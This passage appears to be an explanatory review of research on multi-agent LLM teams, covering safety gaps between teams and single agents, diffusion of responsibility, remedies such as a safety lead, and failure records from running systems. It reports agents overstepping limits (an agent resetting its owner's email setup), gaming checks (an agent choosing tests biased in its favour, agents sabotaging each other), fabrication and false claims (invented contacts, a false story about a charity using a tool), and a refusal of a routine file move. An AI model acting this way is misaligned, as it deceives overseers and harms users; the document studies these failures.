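In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, mostly just did those jobs. Some of the agents with narrow jobs ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders, so agents that objected lost their influence over the proposal. In the bank's case, the objections led only to a plan for compliance paperwork that would help defend the bank against regulators.

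Shen and colleagues also print part of the team's news program. One agent's documentation gives the goal of minimising misinformation, but another agent's code ranks articles by a score that is 70% misinformation rating, with the highest first. Misinformation made up 88% of this program's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's.

The researchers attribute this to splitting up the task, which seems right, but it looks more like a mix-up than a choice of profit over ethics. The ranking formula contains no estimate of views. The program attracted 4.1 million views, more than the single agent's 2.7 million, only because misinformation happened to be popular. Putting the worst articles first would make sense in a tool for moderators, and one agent may have misunderstood what another's module was for. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this would be miscoordination.

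Peer review did not reliably catch such problems. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, a coder that had itself written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

The researchers also generated 90 consultancy teams at random, with 3 to 16 agents each, and prompted some agents to ignore ethics. The mix of prompts mattered more than how the team was organised, which made little difference. In every team that achieved one of the best available trade-offs between business and ethics, either all the agents had ordinary prompts or all were told to ignore ethics. Agents with the same instructions worked together more effectively, and this was equally true when the instructions were to disregard the people affected.

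### One manager and eight coders

Several of the same researchers then tried to close the gap in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), testing five Claude models on the same two programming tasks. Their basic team has one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model and with no conflicting goals. The manager divides the task into eight modules and gives one to each coder. The agents share a folder of files but can't message each other. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

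For sepsis, the safety score is the percentage of cases that the finished program detects. The table shows how many points a single agent and each of four modified teams scored above the basic team.

| Model, sepsis task | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | +59 | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| **Opus 4.7** | +36 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
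| **Opus 4.6** | +35 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | +1 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 |
| **Opus 4.1** | +5 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had by far the largest gap: the best design scored 84 points higher than its basic teams. Since no team can score above 100%, the basic teams must have caught no more than about 16% of sepsis cases on average.

For news, the safety score is the percentage of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

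| Model, news task | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | +3 | +3 | −4 | +5 | +4 |
| **Opus 4.7** | +17 | +9 | +9 | +7 | +15 |
| **Opus 4.6** | +12 | +2 | 0 | +7 | +4 |
| **Sonnet 4.6** | +14 | +9 | +9 | 0 | +12 |
| **Opus 4.1** | +15 | −1 | +9 | −6 | +10 |

Mythos Preview had the smallest gap here. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a more capable model does not necessarily make a safer team. The team's design also matters. Opus 4.1's gap on sepsis is 5 points here but was about 15 in the earlier study, where coders had to approve each other's work.

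Developers could easily miss gaps like these. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) looked at system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. As of August 2026, the only tests of several agents together in these reports were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Neither measures whether a cooperating team keeps to a safety aim.

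### Telling everyone or appointing someone

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of making safety a common goal. The prompt that came closest told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each coder had instructions to fix any safety problem it noticed, even in another coder's module. This did not reliably close the gap. Similarly, an instruction to maximise group revenue was not enough on its own for most of Yadav and colleagues' teams.

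Peer review did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager, and neither did telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager also failed, which makes sense if they rarely noticed any. The group chat closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview on sepsis but had no effect for Opus 4.6.

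The *safety document* states what the whole system must do to be safe. The manager writes it before dividing up the work, and every coder receives a copy. The document usually helped a little, but with Opus 4.6 it closed only a fifth of the gap on sepsis and none of it on news.

The manager makes one of the eight coders the *safety lead*, responsible for checking that the finished system meets the safety goal and allowed to change any file. On sepsis, teams with a lead scored an average of 26 points higher than the basic team across the models, slightly above single agents. But on news, adding a lead closed less than 2 points of the 12-point gap between teams and single agents.

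Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable design. On news, it brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within about 4 points of a single agent. On sepsis, only Opus 4.7 remained below its single agent, by 7 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried these measures in the consultancy, with an ethics lead who had authority over the team from outside the normal chain of command. Opus 4.1 teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent, and teams with both the lead and a document scored highest. But apart from Opus 4.1 and, to some extent, Opus 4.7, the models had only small gaps to close.

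Appointing one agent as lead helped, although making all eight agents responsible did not. In both designs, coders could repair each other's modules and had a prompt about the safety of the whole system. One difference that may explain the result is that a lead does not share the responsibility with other agents.

If one thorough check of the finished program is enough, eight coders with the same goal still have to decide who will do it, like the two cars with a shared payoff. Naming one agent as lead settles this. The lead also acts somewhat like the correction terms in Ilin and Richtárik's robot teams, because it brings effects on the whole into work on the parts. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Testing a lead that may report problems but not edit other coders' files would show how much depends on its authority.

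### Testing, discovering and fixing

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help when others are present. Here, it means that agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. For example, a coding agent might never run the whole program, or it might see that the program misses most sepsis cases and leave the problem for another agent to fix.

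Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program on real data, discovered harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the basic teams did each of these less often than single agents.

This is striking because a team has more chances to pass, since only one coder needs to test the program. Suppose a single agent tests it 90% of the time. Eight coders acting independently would match that if each tested it only 25% of the time, because the chance that none of them did would be 0.75⁸, or about 10%. For the team to do worse, each coder's rate would have to fall from 90% to below 25%.

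The researchers then used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explain. In effect, it compares teams and single agents whose runs had the same record of testing, discovering and fixing. If the behaviours explain the gap, little of it should remain. The table shows the average gain over the basic team, in points, before and after this adjustment.

| Design | Sepsis: gain | Sepsis: after adjustment | News: gain | News: after adjustment |
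|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| **Group chat** | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| **Safety lead** | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| **Safety document** | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| **Lead and document** | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

On sepsis, the single agent's advantage falls from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the three behaviours account for 84% of it. They also account for 76% of the lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. Teams given the document didn't test more or discover more harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders choose more cautiously within their own modules, which would explain why it adds to the benefit of having a lead.

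On news, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, and even that may be due to chance. Agents in the basic teams discovered harm in about 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs, so there were few fixes to count.

The earlier study suggests another explanation for the news results. In Shen and colleagues' tests of Opus 4.1, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's judgement with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone. If a team leaves out the safeguards when it designs the program, counting its later tests and repairs will not reveal the cause.

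Even the 84% does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap on sepsis. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team designs at random, so the differences between designs are causal, but they did not control which runs included a test or a fix. Accounting for testing and discovery alone leaves 16.8 points of the 24.1-point gap. The rest of the reduction comes from also accounting for attempts to fix the program, which are closely related to its final score. The records also don't always show why a coder didn't test. It may have left the job to others, or it may have finished its module before there was a complete program to run.

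The annotation may also be biased, because Sonnet 4.6 had each run's final results when it read the transcripts. Its prompt instructed it not to reason backwards from them and to support every behaviour it recorded with a quotation. Requiring quotations makes it hard to invent a fix, but doesn't stop the annotator from overlooking one in a run that ended badly. Such omissions would make fixing look more closely tied to safety than it is and inflate the 84%.

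Other research suggests that the concern is realistic. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a model judged whether an agent had moved a database correctly. The model confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still marked the run as failed after a false hint from a supposed expert. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that, in the case it tested, an explicit warning did not make a model judge less sensitive to information about earlier evaluations.

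The results given to Sonnet 4.6 were true, so they were less harmful than a false hint. Still, a second annotation without them would be easy to run and much more convincing. The comparisons between team designs don't have this problem, because the safety scores come from running the programs.

### When both targets are out of reach

The instructions for both programming tasks set requirements that cannot all be met. The sepsis program must catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. The budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so even a perfect program would miss half the cases if it stayed within budget. Meeting the 95% target would require catching 27 of the 28 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

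In the news task, neither target can be met, even if the other is ignored. At most 5% of the list's 50 articles may be misinformation, but only 45 of the 90 available articles are reliable, so a full list contains at least 10% misinformation. The list should also attract 5 million views, but the 50 most popular articles get about 4.3 million.

One could therefore argue that the teams did nothing wrong. They could not meet both aims and gave more weight to one. They had no instructions on which aim should come first, although in the sepsis task they were told that a missed case is fatal.

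This is a fair objection to calling every low safety score a failure, but it doesn't explain the gap between teams and single agents, because both had the same model and the same two aims. Someone satisfied with the model's choices when it worked alone would get different choices from the team without having asked for them.

Deliberately putting cost first also doesn't explain the worst results. Mythos Preview's basic teams caught at most 16% of sepsis cases, while treating 14 patients chosen at random would catch about 14% and stay within the budget. A team that put cost first could have done much better with a good program, so these teams seem to have delivered unchecked programs that worked badly.

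The impossible targets limit how far the results apply. If a careful team could meet both aims, an agent might not have to neglect safety to finish its part. In two of the consultancy tasks, on hospital costs and interest-free payment plans, Shen and colleagues found proposals that were both effective and ethical.

### One agent as the standard

Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their target because they regard it as a stand-in for a fully informed, well-aligned decision-maker. They therefore measure residual misalignment against what the model does alone, not what people intend. De Marzo and colleagues' work on opinions has the same limitation.

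The two standards can give different results. In the consultancy, GPT-4.1 had almost no gap between teams and single agents because both gave unethical advice, so a builder who looked only at the gap would see no problem.

A single agent can also be too cautious to be useful. On the sepsis task, Shen and colleagues found that single Opus 4.5 agents mostly wrote programs that treated every patient by default. Such a program gets a perfect safety score at four times the budget, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whom to treat. Some of the teams' lower scores came from trying to choose between patients, which the task required.

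The same difficulty affects the remedies. Mythos Preview's teams with a lead and a document caught a share of sepsis cases about 25 percentage points higher than its single agents did. That could reflect better diagnosis or just more treatment, and the safety score would be the same either way. Srinivasan and colleagues partly allow for this by also testing single agents whose prompts include two extra sentences about safety, and by aiming for the range between the two kinds of single agent.

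The single agent is a much better standard for the bank. Few people would want a consultant to target poor borrowers, and the human raters generally preferred the single agents' proposals in the consultancy. Evaluators therefore have to judge for each task whether closing the gap brings a team closer to what people want.

### Evidence from other models

Models other than Claude may also be affected, although Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and the GPT models in the earlier study had no consistent gap.

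Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT families. Each model answered alone and in groups of two or three copies, which were told to discuss the dilemmas and work towards a shared judgement. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to help more people, all six models judged the harm more acceptable in groups than alone. For GPT-4.1, the shift was statistically significant only in groups of three. Judgements of indirect harm, such as harm caused by flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

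This effect differs from the one in the programming teams. Every agent in these groups saw the whole dilemma, so splitting up the task can't have kept any of them from seeing the moral question. Many people accept harm to one person to save several, so the shift isn't clearly a move away from what people want. But it does show that the answers a model gives when alone are an unreliable guide to its answers in a group, even for GPT-4.1, which had no consistent gap in the consultancy.

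*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, where following an ordinary instruction could lead to harm. Putting a model into a team with a coordinator and an operator consistently raised the rate of harmful outcomes compared with the same model alone. This happened in several team frameworks, including one that paired GPT-5 as the coordinator with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the operator.

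None of these studies tested a safety lead with other companies' models, so the evidence for this remedy is limited to Claude. There is broader evidence that teams can behave worse than their members.

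## Failure records from running agent teams

Most of the experiments so far were designed around one kind of failure. Logs of running systems can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, because researchers start from what a team did and try to work out what went wrong.

### Fourteen types of failure

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 runs of seven frameworks, programs that organise language models into teams. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing a chief executive, a programmer and a reviewer. The teams worked on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks, none of them for paying customers.

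Six experts read 150 records and named the failures they found, without starting from a fixed list. Annotators then labelled the same runs separately, discussed their differences and revised the definitions. Their final agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model, which labelled runs on a larger scale, matched the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is the better measure because, if most failure types were absent from most runs, a model that always answered "absent" would also match the experts often.

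The table shows each type's share of all the failures found. One run can contain several.

| Category | Share | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the role (1.5%) |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
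| **Task verification** | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

None of the six types of "inter-agent misalignment" requires a conflict of goals, though the name suggests one. The most common type, in which an agent acts against its own reasoning, can happen to an agent working alone. In one example, a supervisor agent keeps trying to log in with the wrong kind of username. Another agent has access to documentation that gives the right format but doesn't mention it, and the supervisor doesn't ask. Both agents are already trying to log in, so telling them to pursue a common goal would add nothing.

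Disobeying the task, disobeying the role and drifting off the task are the failure types closest to a divergent effective objective. Together they make up about a fifth of the failures, and some of the agents involved may simply have misread or forgotten their instructions.

### Clearer roles and another round of checking

Cemri and colleagues tried two remedies, clearer prompts and a new team structure, on ChatDev and on AG2, a framework whose agents solved mathematics problems together. In ChatDev, an agent playing the product officer had been ending discussions before the team had covered all the requirements, so the new prompts let only the senior agent end them. Under the new structure, ChatDev's agents kept revising until the technology officer confirmed that they had dealt with every review, and AG2 got a separate verifier that alone could end the work. The table shows the percentage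 of tasks solved.

| Team and test | Original | Clearer prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatDev, the researchers' own programming tasks** | 25.0 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| **ChatDev, HumanEval** | 89.6 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| **AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics** | 84.8 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| **AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics** | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.8 |

The largest gains were about three and five more working programs out of roughly 30, on the researchers' own programming tasks. The better team still failed on about 60% of these tasks. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the failures they identified need more complex solutions.

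Both remedies mainly established who decides when the work is finished, without giving the agents a new objective. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead similarly established who checks the whole program.

More recent work suggests that teams often fail to act on evidence they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 63% of all the failed runs) no agent acted on it. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility, where each agent expects a teammate to deal with a warning, but the record would look the same if the agents had failed to see the warning's significance.

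### Agents that answer to different people

The agents in those frameworks worked for one user at a time. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that received messages from several people with different wishes. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with six agents in a live laboratory system. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but other people and agents could also write to it by email or on Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

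In one case, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it reset its entire local email setup after she had approved the plan twice. Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup, and the email was still in the online mailbox.

In Cosentino and colleagues' regression model, agents with conflicting targets settle somewhere between those targets. Ash's solution instead served neither person, because the password was still there and the owner's email system was broken. Shapira and colleagues note that Ash could have suggested changing the password. They also caution that the case doesn't establish a conflict of values, though Ash's behaviour is consistent with one.

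Another researcher, angry that Ash had published his name, pressed it until it agreed to leave the server. Ash stood by this for over an hour, but agreed to stay as soon as its owner told it that the server was Ash's. Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent picture of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else, and that by default they satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully. If so, an agent may abandon a shared goal in its prompt as soon as someone insists on something else.

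Agents that cooperate can also move away from what people want. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days, designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and wrote instructions for using it. Flux also set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely. The conversation used only about 60,000 tokens, but nobody had assigned the agents this project.

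A researcher asked each of two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. They had the same owner and ran on the same model, but Doug refused and Mira complied. They later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug warned Mira about the request. Mira asked their owner for guidance and adopted Doug's stricter policy. Communicating led the agents to the same policy without a new prompt, but whether that policy was better depended on what their owner wanted.

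On another occasion, both agents rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, and one described their agreement as "good redundancy". But both had checked the claim by asking the same Discord account, which the email said was compromised, so the second agent's check added little.

### One goal for a village of agents

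The AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest, is a public record of agents that often receive one goal for the whole group. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. From April to December 2025, the organisers assigned 19 models 16 goals, including raising money for charity and organising an event. Some goals were competitions, so the agents did not always have a reason to cooperate.

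Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that a shared goal did not keep every agent on task. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 sometimes neglected the goal for weeks to work on spreadsheets. While the agents were organising an event, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Every other agent came to believe the list was real, and the group lost more than eight hours. The agents' readiness to agree with each other made the problem worse.

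In a few trials, the organisers gave a Village goal to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. Newer models stayed on task better, and Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of abandoning goals or inventing resources.

Agents could also lose sight of a goal while working on it together. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the Village as it grew to 27 agents. In one case, a group including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 discussed how to use a tool for asking people to do physical tasks. Within five minutes, they had expanded a proposed scavenger hunt into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense given the one before, but together they made the plan unworkable. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, described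 the pattern as drift towards "locally-sensible actions that are globally thesis-inconsistent".

Ilin and Richtárik's robot teams had a similar problem, but a program could calculate how each route affected the total. The Village agents had no such measure and had to judge their own progress.

Their substitutes for that measure could mislead other people too. To help reduce global poverty, the agents built a tool that checks which benefits a person can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded it as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that Heifer's teams used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. They had come to agree on a false story that helped them promote the tool.

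### Reports from organisations that use agent teams

Few organisations have published first-hand accounts of how they give their agent teams a common goal and what still goes wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is among the most detailed, though it mainly reports experiments.

In one experiment, 45 agents received the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones counted. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code to which the independent agents were restricted. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

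Building a game together was harder for agents than looking for flaws, which they can do without depending much on one another. Anthropic tried three prompts: a basic one that told agents to form teams, one that prescribed types of team, and one that made a single agent the chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often wrote code that conflicted with their teammates' work, then abandoned it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided this by staying out of one another's files. A low rate of conflict can therefore mean that the agents are hardly working together.

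Behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use inspired another experiment, in which three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language without knowing about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

When agents reached a truce, the users did not always get what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to keep whichever version ran fastest. In one of these runs, the agent programming in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up their assignments, leaving two of the three instructions unfulfilled.

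*It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) comes from a small business that ran a team of agents under human leadership. It draws on about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026, with models from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. The business cautions that its figures are counts from one system and are subject to selection effects, but argues that complete transcripts show things a controlled study can't.

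### What a log leaves open

People can misjudge why something happened even when they have a complete transcript. Before the nine-day exchange in Shapira and colleagues' study, the owner of two agents thought they were stuck in an endless conversation and shut one agent down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages. If the owner had instead told the agents to stay on task, and the person had stopped prompting them at the same time, the instruction would have appeared to work.

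To find out whether a common goal helps, researchers would need to give one to some teams at random and keep the rest of the setup the same. None of these records includes such a comparison. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses a controlled design to study a different question, comparing 260 configurations with standardised tools, prompts and computing budgets so that differences in performance can be traced to the team's structure. In the Village, by contrast, the models, goals and number of agents all changed over time.

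Records of failed runs also lack a baseline. Ignored evidence appeared in about 63% of the failures in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, but successful teams may ignore evidence just as often and recover. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its list of failures doesn't cover everything that can go wrong in runs that end correctly. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often failures occur. Their researchers were trying to break the agents, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt to do so.

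The 32.3% share for inter-agent misalignment depends partly on how Cemri and colleagues divided up the failures and on which systems they studied. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a separate list of failure types from each system's own records. On one benchmark, this list recovered experts' labels better than the benchmark's handmade list did. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a builder can't tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failure types the system is most likely to show.

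Finally, poor ability can look like a different goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks in the Village failing to put a product on sale. Tekofsky reports that it kept clicking in the wrong place, but someone who saw only the empty shop might conclude that it had abandoned the goal. o3's weeks on spreadsheets look more like a different effective objective, but o3 might also have been unable to tell that the spreadsheets weren't helping.

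Yadav and colleagues tried to separate such explanations by automating part of the work. Researchers could do something similar with a saved log by restarting many copies of a team from just before the failure. They would give some copies a clearer common goal, give others the missing fact or a working tool, and let the rest continue unchanged.
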